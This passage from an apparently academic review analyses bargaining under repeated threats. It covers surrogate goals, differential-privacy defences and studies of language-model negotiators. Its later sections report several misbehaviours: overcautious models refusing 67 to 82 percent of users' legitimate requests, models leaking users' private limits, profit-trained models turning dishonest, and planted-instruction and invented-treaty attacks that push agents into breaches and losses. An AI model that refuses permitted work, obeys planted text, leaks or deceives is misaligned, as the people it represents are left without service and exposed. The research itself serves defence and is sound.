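These results assume that agents declare their true limits. The rules discourage buyers from declaring too high a limit, because they might have to pay it, but not from declaring too low a limit. A firm that values fuel at 60 could declare 25. The third party would then match it only with suppliers willing to accept 25 or less, so the firm would be sure of a good price. Buron and colleagues leave this problem open.

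Matching can also become a new way to probe. If the third party turns down a declaration of 25, the firm learns that the supplier wants more, and it can declare 30 next time. A failed match only delays the firm. The third party would have to limit how often anyone can revise a declaration. It also needs the power to enforce trades, so the scheme suits an organised market but not dealings with a gang.

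### Conceding with a set probability

A target can also make excessive demands unprofitable without always refusing them. Suppose two parties can share 10 if they agree and get nothing otherwise, and the target considers 5 each fair. If the other side claims 6, the target accepts with probability just below 5/6. Claiming 6 then earns slightly less than 6 × 5/6 = 5 on average, so the other side would have done better to ask for 5. For any claim *x* above 5, the target accepts with probability just below 5/*x*.

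| Other side's claim | Chance that the target accepts | Target's average share | Other side's average share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100% | 5 | 5 |
| 6 | Just under 83% | 3.3 | Just under 5 |
| 8 | Just under 63% | 1.25 | Just under 5 |
| 9 | Just under 56% | 0.56 | Just under 5 |

A target that refused every unfair claim would get nothing in the last three rows. The random rule is most useful when the two sides honestly disagree about what is fair. If the other side sincerely believes it deserves 6 and will never ask for less, the two sides still reach a deal about five times in six. If it believes it deserves 9, they fail nearly half the time. If the target revised its idea of fairness after many failures, others could gain by pretending to hold extreme views.

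The rule fails if the other side can try again. Suppose it claims 9 and, if refused, asks for 5. It gets 9 about five times in nine and 5 otherwise, which averages 7.2. The target must therefore make its refusals final or base its chance of accepting on everything the other side could still get. Final refusals also rule out honest second offers, for instance when the other side has learned that its alternatives are worse than it thought.

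The target also needs to know what the deal is worth to the other side. Suppose the firm values fuel at 60 and believes that it costs the supplier 10. An even split means a price of 35 and a gain of 25 for the supplier. If the supplier asks for 45, it would gain 35, so the firm should accept with a probability just below 25/35, or 71 percent. But if the fuel really costs the supplier 30, then 45 is the even split, and the firm turns down a fair offer 29 percent of the time. If the firm believes whatever the supplier says about its costs, a supplier with costs of 10 can claim costs of 30 and charge 45 every time.

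Random acceptance does not hide the concession point either. Any payment of 45 proves that the fuel is worth at least 45 to the firm. The supplier can also learn from how often the firm accepts, since a firm that valued fuel at 50 would accept 45 only 57 percent of the time. The supplier cannot profit from this knowledge while the firm keeps to its rule, but somebody else might profit from it.

Against extortion, the rule is almost as harsh as outright refusal. The man who threatens to burn the firm's van would get nothing by leaving the firm alone, so to deter him, the firm must ensure that threatening leaves him worse off on average. If he demands 40 and a fire costs him 20, the firm can pay with a probability of just under one third. If he carries out the threat whenever the firm refuses, the firm loses about 53 on average each time he threatens, compared with 60 if it always refuses.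 If the fire costs him nothing, or the firm has no idea what it costs him, the firm can deter him reliably only by never paying.

### Disguising a series of offers

A target that makes its own offers can reveal its limit through their pattern. Rani (2026), in *Behavioral Privacy Leakage in Agentic Negotiation*, gives the example of Alice, whose software agent negotiates a health insurance premium with a budget of $3,000. Cryptography hides the budget from the insurer. But when the agent offers $2,600, then $2,850, then $2,950, the insurer can guess from the shrinking increases that the limit is close to $3,000.

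Rani distinguishes four kinds of leakage:

- *Temporal leakage* comes from how quickly the agent responds, which may show urgency.
- *Trajectory leakage* comes from the shape of the whole path of offers.
- *Concession leakage* comes from the size and rate of the individual concessions.
- *Convergence leakage* comes from how many rounds the agent takes to settle and how its offers level off.

Rani's defence adds random noise to each offer, more in the early rounds and less as agreement approaches, and cuts back any offer that exceeds the budget. The aim is *differential privacy*, a standard that computer scientists developed for databases. Here it requires that two nearby budgets produce similar offers. The probability of any set of offer sequences under one budget must be at most e^ε times its probability under the other, plus a small allowance. A smaller ε means more privacy.

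To test the defence, Rani simulated 3,000 negotiations with budgets between $2,000 and $8,000 and trained three kinds of prediction program to guess the budget. A guess counted as correct if it was within about $300 of the actual budget (5 percent of the range). Always guessing the middle of the range would be right about 10 percent of the time.

| Measure | Without noise | With noise |
|---|---|---|
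| Correct guesses, boosted decision trees | 81.7% | 38.5% |
| Correct guesses, random forest | 83.3% | 40.2% |
| Correct guesses, neural network | 83.0% | 32.5% |
| Negotiations that reach a deal | 97.0% | 90.4% |
| Agreed price as a share of the limit | 0.890 | 0.908 |

The negotiations also took about 1.4 times as long. Rani counts the change in the last row as a slight benefit, but a buyer would see it as a cost. With a budget of $3,000, Alice would pay about $2,724 instead of $2,670.

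The drop in correct guesses is better evidence for the defence than the formal guarantee is. Rani's formula divides the largest difference that the budget can make to an offer by the amount of noise. With the experiment's settings, this gives an ε of 20 for the last round alone, and e^20 is about 485 million, so the guarantee rules out very little. The proof also assumes that the agent caps offers at a public ceiling above the budget, but in the experiment it capped them at the budget itself. A careful observer could notice that no offer ever exceeds that amount.

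The programs in the test only observed and could not choose what to ask. One adapted to the noise and still guessed correctly only 34.1 percent of the time. A prober, however, can name a price and wait for a yes or no, and noise in the firm's offers does not obscure that answer. To obscure it, the firm would sometimes have to refuse sums it would rather pay, or pay sums above its limit. Rani also warns that leakage adds up when the same agent negotiates repeatedly. If the budget stays the same and the noise is independent, averaging over 25 negotiations reduces the random error to a fifth.

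### Agreeing on a price without showing the limits

The two sides could avoid revealing offers by letting a computation set the price. In *Ransomware Negotiation*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2025) designed such a procedure for negotiations between an organisation and criminals who have encrypted its data and demand payment for the key. The victim enters the most it would pay, and the attacker enters the least it would accept. The price is then set using a *garbled circuit*, an encrypted calculation that two parties can carry out together without seeing each other's inputs. Each run took less than 53 milliseconds, which matters because a victim loses money while its systems are down.

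The price depends partly on chance. Suppose the victim's limit is 60 and the parties have agreed that the low price will be a quarter of whatever the limit is. The rules then give these results:

| Attacker's minimum | What the victim pays | Average payment |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 15 | 15 with probability 2/3, 60 with probability 1/3 | 30 |
| Between 15 and 60 | 60 or nothing, with equal probability | 30 |
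| Above 60 | Nothing, and there is no deal | 0 |

In the first two rows, the attacker has to hand over the key whatever the victim pays. Zhang and colleagues suggest enforcing the exchange through an insurer or a *smart contract*, a program that releases the money once the victim has checked the key.

The inputs stay secret, but the payment can reveal the victim's limit. If limits cannot exceed 100, a payment of 60 shows that the limit is 60, while a payment of 15 shows only that it is either 15 or 60. The procedure protects the victim better when there is no deal, because the attacker then learns only that the limit is below the figure it entered. But if the attacker can run the calculation again with a lower figure, it can search for the limit in the usual way.

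Entering the true figure is best for the victim but not for every attacker, although Zhang and colleagues argue that it is best for both sides if limits are spread evenly over a known range. An attacker with a minimum of 40 would get only 30 on average from the victim in the example, so it would have done better to enter more than 60 and avoid the deal. If victims' limits are spread evenly between 0 and 100, this attacker's best entry is 80, twice its true minimum. Attackers who exaggerate would miss some deals that both sides would have accepted.

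### Redirecting the threat

A target that accepts it will face threats can also try to make them less harmful. A *surrogate goal* is something the target does not value but instructs its negotiator to protect as if it did. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016, and Tobias Baumann named it in a 2017 blog post.

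Suppose the delivery firm hires a manager to deal with the man who threatens to burn its vans. Burning a van costs him 20, so the firm tells her to treat a threat to burn 20 of his own money exactly as she would treat a threat to burn a van. He can now demand 40 and threaten to burn his own money instead. If she pays, both sides end up as they would have under the original threat. If she refuses and he carries out the threat, he still loses 20, but the firm keeps its van. She could give him a reason to switch by treating a threat to burn only 19 the same way.

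The surrogate threat should not be much cheaper for him to carry out than the real one. If burning 5 were enough, refusals would hurt him less, and he would take more risks. In the earlier example, where targets have concession points of 20 or 60, he would demand 60 once the chance of facing the weaker target passed 38 percent, instead of 50 percent. He must also believe that the manager will respond to the surrogate threat as she would to the real one. If he suspects that she has secret orders to ignore threats to his own money, he will go back to threatening vans.

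A surrogate goal therefore does not hide the concession point. The manager has to pay as readily to save the man's money as she would to save a van, so he learns just as much from her answers. But a surrogate goal does reduce the damage from probing. The manager refused four threats in seven months from the threatener who searched by halving. With a surrogate goal, the firm would have kept the four vans it lost to those refusals, worth 240 in total.

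#### Improving the outcome without predicting it

Surrogate goals are one kind of *safe Pareto improvement*, a change that leaves every party at least as well off however they would otherwise have bargained. Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer introduced the concept in 2022 to address the fact that people often cannot agree on what would happen without a deal. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) gives the example of choosing between letting two people play Chicken and giving each $5. In Chicken, each player dares or swerves, and both suffer badly if both dare. Whether the $5 is better depends on how they would have played.

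Oesterheld and Conitzer's solution is to replace the game with one that has the same strategic structure but better outcomes. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) states the main assumption: once the players have ruled out plainly inferior actions, they will play two games with the same structure in the same way. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, give an example based on Chicken:

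| Player 1, Player 2 | Original payoffs | Payoffs in the replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Dare, dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| Dare, swerve | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| Swerve, dare | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Swerve, swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

Each new payoff is half the old one plus 2.5. This keeps each player's preferences the same, even between gambles, so neither has a new reason to dare or to swerve. No outcome is worse for either player, and most are better. A coin flip over who swerves would not achieve this, because if each player plans to dare and expects the other to swerve, each expects a payoff of 5 and will reject a coin flip worth 3.

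To play the replacement game, the players first commit to what they will do for each combination of the symbols "dare" and "swerve", and then each writes one down. If both write "dare", for example, they hold a lottery in which both actually dare with probability 5/12 and both swerve otherwise. For some other combinations, one player has to pay the other. Sauerberg and Oesterheld found that such payments made safe improvements considerably more common, and larger, in randomly generated games. This scheme requires commitments that each side can trust, and few extortionists can offer them.

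#### Why the parties might not agree to it

In April 2026, the Center on Long-Term Risk published a research agenda on safe Pareto improvements, motivated by the danger of conflict between advanced AI systems. Besides surrogate goals, the agenda discusses *simulated conflict*, in which the parties bargain as before but, if they fail to agree, accept the result of a simulated war instead of fighting a real one.

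The agenda's main concern is that AI systems or their overseers might make commitments that rule out such improvements later or weaken other parties' reasons to agree to them. For example, a party might demand 60 percent of a disputed resource because it expects a simulated war, when it would have demanded only 50 percent if it had expected a real, more costly one. The other side may then refuse to take part in the simulation. One way to prevent this is to require the party to make the same demand whether or not the other side takes part. But a party that always demands 60 percent meets this requirement even if it raised its demand from 50 because it expected the other side to agree to the simulation. A stricter requirement is that the party demand only what it would have demanded had it known from the start that the other side would not take part. The agenda leaves open whether the stricter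 requirement is necessary.

The order of decisions also matters, because the firm may decide to be tougher once it has stopped fearing for its vans. The agenda therefore suggests that a party may have to adopt a surrogate goal before it makes any other bargaining commitments. The parties may also disagree about which improvement to adopt, which would give them a new bargaining problem.

Another gap is that even if a surrogate goal is better for the firm than its old way of bargaining, the firm might do better still by telling the manager to refuse surrogate threats more often. If the firm does that, the threatener has no reason to make them.

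#### Tests on language models

Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, tested whether language models can treat a surrogate threat like a real one. They wrote 101 scenarios with the help of GPT-4. In one, a fraudulent company demands that a restaurant owner buy a listing in its directory. In the ordinary version, it threatens to spread damaging rumours about the restaurant, and in the surrogate version, it threatens to burn the same amount of its own money. Each scenario also had a pointless version, with a threat that a sensible negotiator would ignore.

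The researchers compared four methods. The simplest was a written instruction explaining the surrogate goal. The second was fine-tuning, or further training on examples. In the third, the model decided whether a message contained a surrogate threat, translated any such threat into the corresponding ordinary threat, and answered the translation in a fresh session with no mention of surrogate goals. The fourth was the third method with fine-tuning for the translation step.

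Fine-tuning came closest to making the model give in equally often to both kinds of threat, with the three-step method close behind. The simple instruction did much worse. To check that the models did not start protecting money for its own sake, the researchers also used 1,216 scenarios in which money might burn but no one made a threat. In these scenarios, the three-step method changed the models' choices by roughly 1 to 5 percentage points, compared with about 9 for fine-tuning. It also had little or no effect on general ability, so the researchers preferred it overall.

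The models were already old when the paper appeared. In April 2024, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5, which refused to translate so many threats that the three-step method gave usable answers in only 55 of the 101 scenarios. Current models may well follow the simple instruction better. Without special instructions, even strong models in the study often gave in to pointless threats as readily as to real ones, so the researchers had to tell them not to.

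The experiment tested only how the target responds, with no threatener choosing between the two kinds of threat. The results therefore show that a model can be made to respond alike to both, but not that threateners would switch to the harmless one. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest measuring how much other agents can extract with each kind of threat.

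## Evidence from states, laboratories and software negotiators

The arguments so far rest mainly on models. Three of their predictions matter most for probing: targets hide their concession points, threateners exploit what they learn, and targets resist more when they expect further demands. The last is the easiest to study, because an outsider can often judge whether a threatener is likely to make more demands but can rarely find out how much a target would have conceded.

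### States facing a coercer that may return

Sechser (2018), in *Reputations and Signaling in Coercive Bargaining*, compared the outcomes of more than 200 coercive threats between states. Sechser argues that giving in harms a state's reputation, but that this matters only if someone is likely to challenge the state again. States should therefore give in more readily to a coercer that cannot easily come back. The data fit this argument, since coercers less able to start new challenges succeeded more often.

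*Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, by Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro, reports that targets in Sechser's data resisted more when the coercer was nearby, had been aggressive towards them before, or could project military power. Fear of further demands is a plausible reason, because proximity and military reach should also make a threat easier to carry out, which would otherwise make targets more likely to give in. But Sechser acknowledges that the data cannot prove this. A target with a history of conflict may also have better defences, or may simply hate the coercer.

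The data also include only threats that somebody chose to make. Suppose a successful threat is worth 40 to a coercer that cannot make further demands and 100 to one that can, and either loses 20 if the target refuses. The first should make a threat only if its chance of success is above one third, and the second only if it is above one sixth. If targets' chances of giving in are spread evenly between 0 and 100 percent, the first coercer's threats succeed 67 percent of the time and the second's 58 percent. The coercer that can make further demands succeeds less often even though targets treat both alike.

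Selection can also hide resistance. A coercer that expects a wary target to refuse may drop the threat or ask for less, so the target's willingness to refuse never appears in the data.

*Goliath's Curse* (Sechser, 2010) uses reputation to explain why states' threats often fail even though they usually target much weaker opponents. In Sechser's model, a challenger can compensate the target for the harm to its reputation by demanding less or offering something in return, but only if the challenger knows how large that harm is. Sechser argues that strong challengers are more likely to underestimate it. Suppose the delivery firm would pay 60 in a single round to save its van, but expects paying to cost it 30 in higher demands later. It will then pay at most 30 now. A gang that estimates that later cost at only 10 will demand 50, and the firm will refuse.

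Sechser illustrates the model with the 1939 crisis between the Soviet Union and Finland. The Soviet Union demanded Finnish territory near Leningrad and offered a larger area elsewhere in exchange, but Finland refused and ended up at war with a far stronger neighbour. This single case shows that the mechanism is possible but not that it is common. A commentary for H-Diplo/ISSF, a series of scholarly roundtables, lists several rival explanations for such failures, including that powerful states simply ask for too much. That explanation is hard to separate from Sechser's, because the challenger in his model also asks for too much.

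#### Doubting that a concession will buy peace

Cebul and colleagues think a target may refuse because it expects to suffer whatever it does, which is a simpler reason than hoping to discourage later demands. If the firm sees an even chance that the man will burn the van after taking the money, paying removes only half the danger, so the firm should pay at most 30. That limit applies even if the man learns nothing from the firm's answer.

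Iraq's foreign minister, Tariq Aziz, complained about United Nations weapons inspections that Iraq could go from meeting 20 percent of the demands to meeting 70 percent and still have no guarantee against attack. Libya's ruler, Muammar al-Gadhafi, by contrast, sought and received American assurances before he dismantled his nuclear programme in 2003. The United States intervened against his government in 2011, which probably made later assurances harder to believe.

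To test the idea, Cebul and colleagues surveyed 1,028 Americans in March 2018 about an imaginary crisis in 2025. In the scenario, China demands that the United States recognise its claim to the Senkaku Islands, which Japan administers and China calls the Diaoyu Islands. It threatens to pressure American forces nearby if the United States refuses. The researchers randomly varied which country was stronger in the region and whether China had kept an earlier territorial bargain with Vietnam or had pressed for more. The table gives the average effect of each change. The two beliefs are on a scale from 0 to 4, and willingness to resist has four levels.

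| Change to the story | Belief that China will carry out its threat | Belief that China will hold back after a concession | Willingness to resist |
|---|---|---|---|
| China is the stronger side | +0.40 | −0.18 | −0.18 |
| China kept its bargain with Vietnam | No clear change | +0.34 | −0.29 |

A record of restraint had a modest effect, making respondents about 13 percent less willing to resist. It raised the average rating of how likely China was to hold back from 1.72 to 2.06, where 2 means "as likely as not", and accounted for less than 2 percent of the variation in willingness to resist. Chinese superiority made people doubt that a concession would bring peace, but it strengthened their belief in the threat by more. On balance, superiority helped the coercer, so the survey does not directly support the idea that strength makes threats fail.

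Random assignment removes the selection problem, but the survey asked ordinary citizens, not leaders, about a crisis in which they had nothing to lose. It also asked whether China would cause trouble after a concession, not whether China would learn from one. Cebul and colleagues suggest a comparison for future research that would test probing more directly. A target should resist more when later demands are likely to resemble the present one, because a concession then reveals more about what the target will concede next.

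### Reputation and deception in the laboratory

In *The Effect of Repeated Play on Reputation Building* (Tingley and Walter, 2011), Princeton students played a game in which a defender meets four or eight challengers in turn. Each challenger decides whether to enter. If one enters, the defender fights or backs down, and all later challengers see what the defender did. A third of the defenders were "committed", meaning they earned more by fighting than by backing down. The rest earned 160 points by backing down, 70 by fighting and 300 if the challenger stayed out.

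An uncommitted defender therefore loses 90 points by fighting, but gains 140 for each later challenger it keeps out and would otherwise have backed down to. Fighting the first challenger brings a net gain if it deters just one of the others. With eight challengers, the theory predicts that uncommitted defenders would always fight the first three if they entered, so those three will stay out. With four challengers, it predicts that defenders will fight less often and that about 36 percent of challengers will enter.

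Among the students, however, more than 80 percent of first challengers entered in the shorter game, and about as many did in the longer one. Most uncommitted defenders backed down against them. Defenders facing eight challengers fought the first one 24 percentage points less often than those facing four, although they had more to gain from a tough reputation. After playing the whole series four times, about half of them still backed down at the first challenge.

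Expecting further challenges made defenders resist more. In a version with only one challenger, just 8 percent of uncommitted defenders chose to fight, far fewer than in the longer games. But doubling the number of challengers did not increase the effect, and many defenders kept fighting until the second-to-last challenger, when a tough reputation was worth almost nothing. One student advised backing down only in the last round because nobody would see the result.

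Individual differences explain part of this pattern. Nearly half of the defenders never tried to build a reputation, and some wrote afterwards that taking the 160 points every time was best. A threatener facing such people could identify many weak targets with its first demand, although in theory patient ones should hide their weakness by resisting. It would learn less from later demands, because the targets still resisting would include weak ones who bluff for longer than the theory predicts.

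Challengers entered more often against a defender they had seen back down. Defenders who fought at the start earned less in the first round but more later. Some of that later gain may reflect skill, since defenders chose whether to fight and the better players may have been more likely to do so.

#### When the same two people meet again

Tingley and Walter's defenders faced a new challenger each time, but Boles, Croson and Murnighan (2000), in *Deception and Retribution in Repeated Ultimatum Bargaining*, kept the same pair together for four rounds. In each round, a proposer offered a responder part of a sum of money. If the responder refused, the proposer got nothing and the responder got a smaller outside option, which was in effect the least the responder should accept.

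| Round | Sum to divide | Responder's outside option |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $27 | $2 |
| 2 | $47 | $3 |
| 3 | $25 | $5 |
| 4 | $13 | $1 |

In some pairs, the proposer knew only that the outside option lay between $1 and $8, or the responder knew only that the sum lay between $10 and $50. Both players could send written messages and could lie in them. After two rounds, the experimenters told some pairs what the hidden amounts had been, and all the pairs then played two more rounds.

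In theory, a responder gains a good deal by hiding the outside option. In the second round, a proposer who knows the option is worth $3 should offer just over $3, while one who doesn't know should offer just over $8. Boles and colleagues report that proposers and responders chose deceptive strategies about equally often, but proposers told more outright lies. Both sides deceived more when their private information was never revealed, and proposers deceived most when they had the most to gain.

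Responders punished exposed liars by refusing their offers more often than similar offers from honest proposers or from liars who had not been exposed. A responder who would get $3 by refusing, and who turns down $9 out of $47, gives up $6 to make the proposer lose $38. The punishment achieved little, because proposers hardly changed their behaviour after exposure.

The experiment supports the prediction that people hide their limits, but provides less evidence about the ratchet effect. The experimenters revealed the secrets, so proposers did not have to learn them through their offers. Boles and colleagues also changed the outside option every round, so a proposer who learned that it had been $3 could not assume it still was.

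### Software that gives away its limit

Programs that negotiate for people often reveal what Boles and colleagues' responders tried to hide. In *Faithful Delegates?*, Liu (2026) introduced SovereignNegotiation-Bench, a test in which a language model bargains for a user over things like refunds, bills and second-hand goods. The user sets a limit that the model must not exceed. Liu ran 17 openly available models through 1,435 scenarios each, against a scripted opponent.

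The models disclosed their user's limit to the opponent in 2 to 80 percent of the negotiations, depending on the model, but agreed to terms worse than the limit in only 1 to 26 percent. Of the 17 models, 16 disclosed the limit more often than they accepted terms worse than it. In one negotiation over an internet bill, the opponent had offered a $140 credit. The model countered with $165 but added that its client would file a complaint unless the two sides agreed on at least $145. The final credit was $145.

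Liu tested each situation with a cooperative opponent and with six pressure tactics. A breach means breaking the user's limit, acting without the user's permission or revealing private information. A full success means reaching the right outcome without any breach. The models did this 38 percent of the time against the cooperative opponent. The table gives the average changes in percentage points.

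| Opponent's tactic | Negotiations with a breach | Negotiations in which the model reveals the limit | Full successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very low offers and slow concessions | +6 | +3 | −7 |
| Claiming that an offer is final | +3 | +3 | −9 |
| Asking for the limit or a private fact | +4 | +1 | −3 |
| False deadline | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| Invented law or company policy | 0 | −2 | +1 |
| Planted instruction | +16 | +3 | −12 |

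The planted instruction did the most damage. The opponent might, for example, present a demand for the user's passport number as an automated compliance check. This exploits a security weakness and has little to do with bargaining. The more surprising result for probing is in the third row, where asking for private information made the models reveal the limit only slightly more often, because they so often volunteered it. A prober facing one of the worse models could learn the limit just by reading its messages, without making a series of demands.

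Liu ran the models with little or no reasoning before each reply and did not include the leading commercial ones. Li and Shi (2026), in *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?*, tested 13 models, including several commercial ones, on their benchmark, PrincipalBench. Another language model plays the opponent and uses flattery, invented urgency and repeated questions. In one scenario, the model is selling a car for $15,000 and must not reveal that the seller would take $12,000.

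Nine of the 13 models mostly resisted the opponent and still did what their user asked. They revealed some withheld fact in 12 percent of runs on the main scenarios and 18 percent on newer ones, and leaked a private limit, such as a price floor, in 2 and 9 percent, respectively. Three other models leaked hardly anything and never a private limit, but they failed to carry out their user's legitimate requests in 67 and 82 percent of runs on the two sets. These rates are not comparable with Liu's, because many of Li and Shi's scenarios do not involve a price.

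The three cautious models show the drawback of a refusal policy in a new form, because they kept the limit safe but were of little use to the people they represented. Li and Shi wrote instructions telling the models to treat the opponent as an adversary and keep every public offer strictly inside the private limit. In a single run, these instructions cut one model's overall failure rate from 25 to 12 percent but made the overcautious models refuse even more. They also led some models to mistake their own user for the opponent in 9 of 12 test cases, which fell to 3 of 12 when each message was labeled with its sender.

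Li and Shi argue that the trade-off between leaking and refusing too much is structural, because none of the methods they tried avoided it. But their training experiments used models with only 8 billion parameters, so larger models or other methods may avoid it.

### Knowing a limit and using it

A revealed limit hurts the target only if the other side exploits it. Liu's scripted opponent always does so by offering exactly the limit once it detects it, and then it does not change its offer. When Liu made a simple rule-based negotiator state its limit, the negotiator's share of the available gain fell from 70 percent to zero.

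Liu also added such a sentence to the opening messages of two language models. The models lost 30 and 32 percent of the available gain as a result, counting only negotiations that ended in a deal both with and without the sentence and in which the model had not revealed the limit on its own. If the delivery firm would pay up to 60 for fuel and could get it for 20 at best, it would lose about 12 or 13. Liu treats these figures as a worst case, because real opponents may not be so ruthless.

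Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026), in *Used Car Salesbots?*, found that language models were not. They had each of five models negotiate against itself over cheap goods such as rice and soap, with 80 negotiations for each arrangement of who knew what. In each of up to six rounds, both sides named a price at the same time. If the buyer's price was at least the seller's, they traded at the midpoint of the two prices.

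When one side knew both limits and the other knew only a range, the informed side got 28 to 42 percent of the gain on average, depending on the model and the role. Under standard theory, it should have taken most of the gain. When both sides knew both limits, they split the gain roughly evenly, so knowing more than the other side was a disadvantage.

The offers explain much of this. In about two thirds of negotiations, the uninformed side opened with a price beyond the other's true limit. A buyer who knows only that rice costs the seller between $1.20 and $2.10 may start near $1.20, even if the cost is $1.70. The uninformed side's ignorance works like one of Schelling's commitments, because it does not know that it is asking for too much. The informed side opened more softly and conceded more, as if any deal would satisfy it.

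Another language model rated how truthfully the informed models spoke about their own limits, from 0 for outright lies to 4 for full openness. The informed models averaged between 1.0 and 1.3, where 1 means misleading but technically true, so they were not holding back out of honesty. The uninformed side tended to believe them, yet still got the better price. In a test with one model, removing the messages roughly halved the uninformed buyer's advantage but made no clear difference to the uninformed seller's.

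The design favoured the uninformed side in some ways, since the two sides' possible limits never overlapped, so a deal was always possible, and each model faced only a copy of itself. A threatener built to make money might also behave differently. Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained the small model Qwen3-8B to maximise its profit. As a seller that knew the buyer's limit, it raised prices by 35 or 47 percent of the available gain, depending on the training method. With the second method, the average price was above the buyer's limit, so the untrained buyer lost money. Trained buyers that knew the seller's limit lowered prices by about 45 percent of the gain.

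The trained models also became less honest, although the training did not reward dishonesty. The failure to exploit a known limit is therefore probably specific to models that have not been trained to bargain. A target should not rely on it, because anyone who uses a program to negotiate has an obvious reason to train it for profit.

### Odd tactics and unstable limits

Paying more than its own limit is a worse mistake for a buyer than revealing that limit. In *Whimsical Strategies Break AI Agents*, Huang, Payne and colleagues at Microsoft Research (2026) looked for ways to cause such mistakes. In their game, a seller has ten coffee beans, which it values at $4 each. A buyer has $30 and values each bean at $8. They have five turns, and any price between $4 and $8 per bean benefits both.

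The researchers wanted tactics that human testers would not think of. They gave a language model 2,500 Wikipedia articles, on subjects from negotiation to neural networks, and had it turn each into about a dozen bargaining tactics. One buyer cited a "Geneva Coffee Convention" that supposedly capped the price at $2 a bean. Another said its payment software had reached a mathematical limit and could not pay more than $3.

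When GPT-5 played both sides without such tactics, all 1,000 games ended in deals that benefited both. As the seller against buyers using the odd tactics, it accepted a loss in 0.5 percent of games. Gemini 2.5 Flash did so in 0.2 percent, and Qwen3-4B, a much smaller model, in 17.1 percent. A seller would lose $10, for example, by selling all ten beans, worth $40 in total, for $3 each.

Models coped well with familiar tactics such as extreme opening offers and appeals to authority, often naming the tactic in their reasoning. Huang and colleagues suggest that odd tactics work because training has not prepared the models for them. This explanation is plausible but unproven, and odd and familiar tactics overlap, since an invented treaty is also an appeal to authority. Invented laws and policies made no clear difference in Liu's tests. The two results are compatible because a tactic that succeeds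 once in 200 games would barely change an average.

Even rare successes complicate the search for a concession point. The searches described earlier treat the point as a fixed number, so a refusal of $3 rules out $3 from then on. But if the right story can make a seller accept $3 for something worth $4 to it, the refusal shows only that the last story did not work. A prober can then vary the story as well as the sum. This may be easy for a program that can generate 30,000 stories, unless the target remembers earlier attempts and becomes suspicious. Huang and colleagues' sellers could not remember earlier attempts, because every game started afresh.

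### Which studies test a series of threats

None of these studies tests the whole process, in which one threatener makes several demands of the same target and uses what it learns from each answer.

| Study | What the target faces | Does the same party come back? | Can it use earlier answers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sechser (2018) | Real threats between states | In some cases | Perhaps, but the comparison is between threats, not steps in a search |
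| Cebul and colleagues | One imaginary demand | Respondents can only guess | No |
| Tingley and Walter | The same challenge four or eight times | No, each challenger is new | Yes, later challengers see them |
| Boles and colleagues | Four offers | Yes | Partly, but the limit changes each round |
| Liu | One negotiation under a scripted tactic | No | Only within the negotiation |
| Li and Shi | One conversation under social pressure | No | Only within the conversation |
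| Miceli-Barone and colleagues | One negotiation of up to six rounds | No | Only within the negotiation |
| Huang and colleagues | One negotiation of five turns | No | Only within the negotiation |

Learning within a single negotiation differs from probing over months. A buyer who refuses a price in the second of six rounds loses nothing if the two sides agree in the third, whereas the delivery firm loses a van each time it refuses. Rani's experiment and the tests of surrogate goals also don't show what happens under repeated probing, because neither included a threatener that could adapt its demands.

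In a fairly simple direct experiment, one player, the threatener, would make ten demands of a target whose concession point stays fixed, and the target would lose a set amount for each refusal. In half of the pairs, the threatener would see each answer before making its next demand. In the other half, it would see no answers until the end, so the target would have no reason to hide its concession point. If targets refuse the same demand more often when the threatener can see their answers, the difference would measure how much they conceal. Comparing the threatener's income in the two groups would show whether learning raises it. Theory predicts that learning does not raise the threatener's income in the two-round example worked out earlier.
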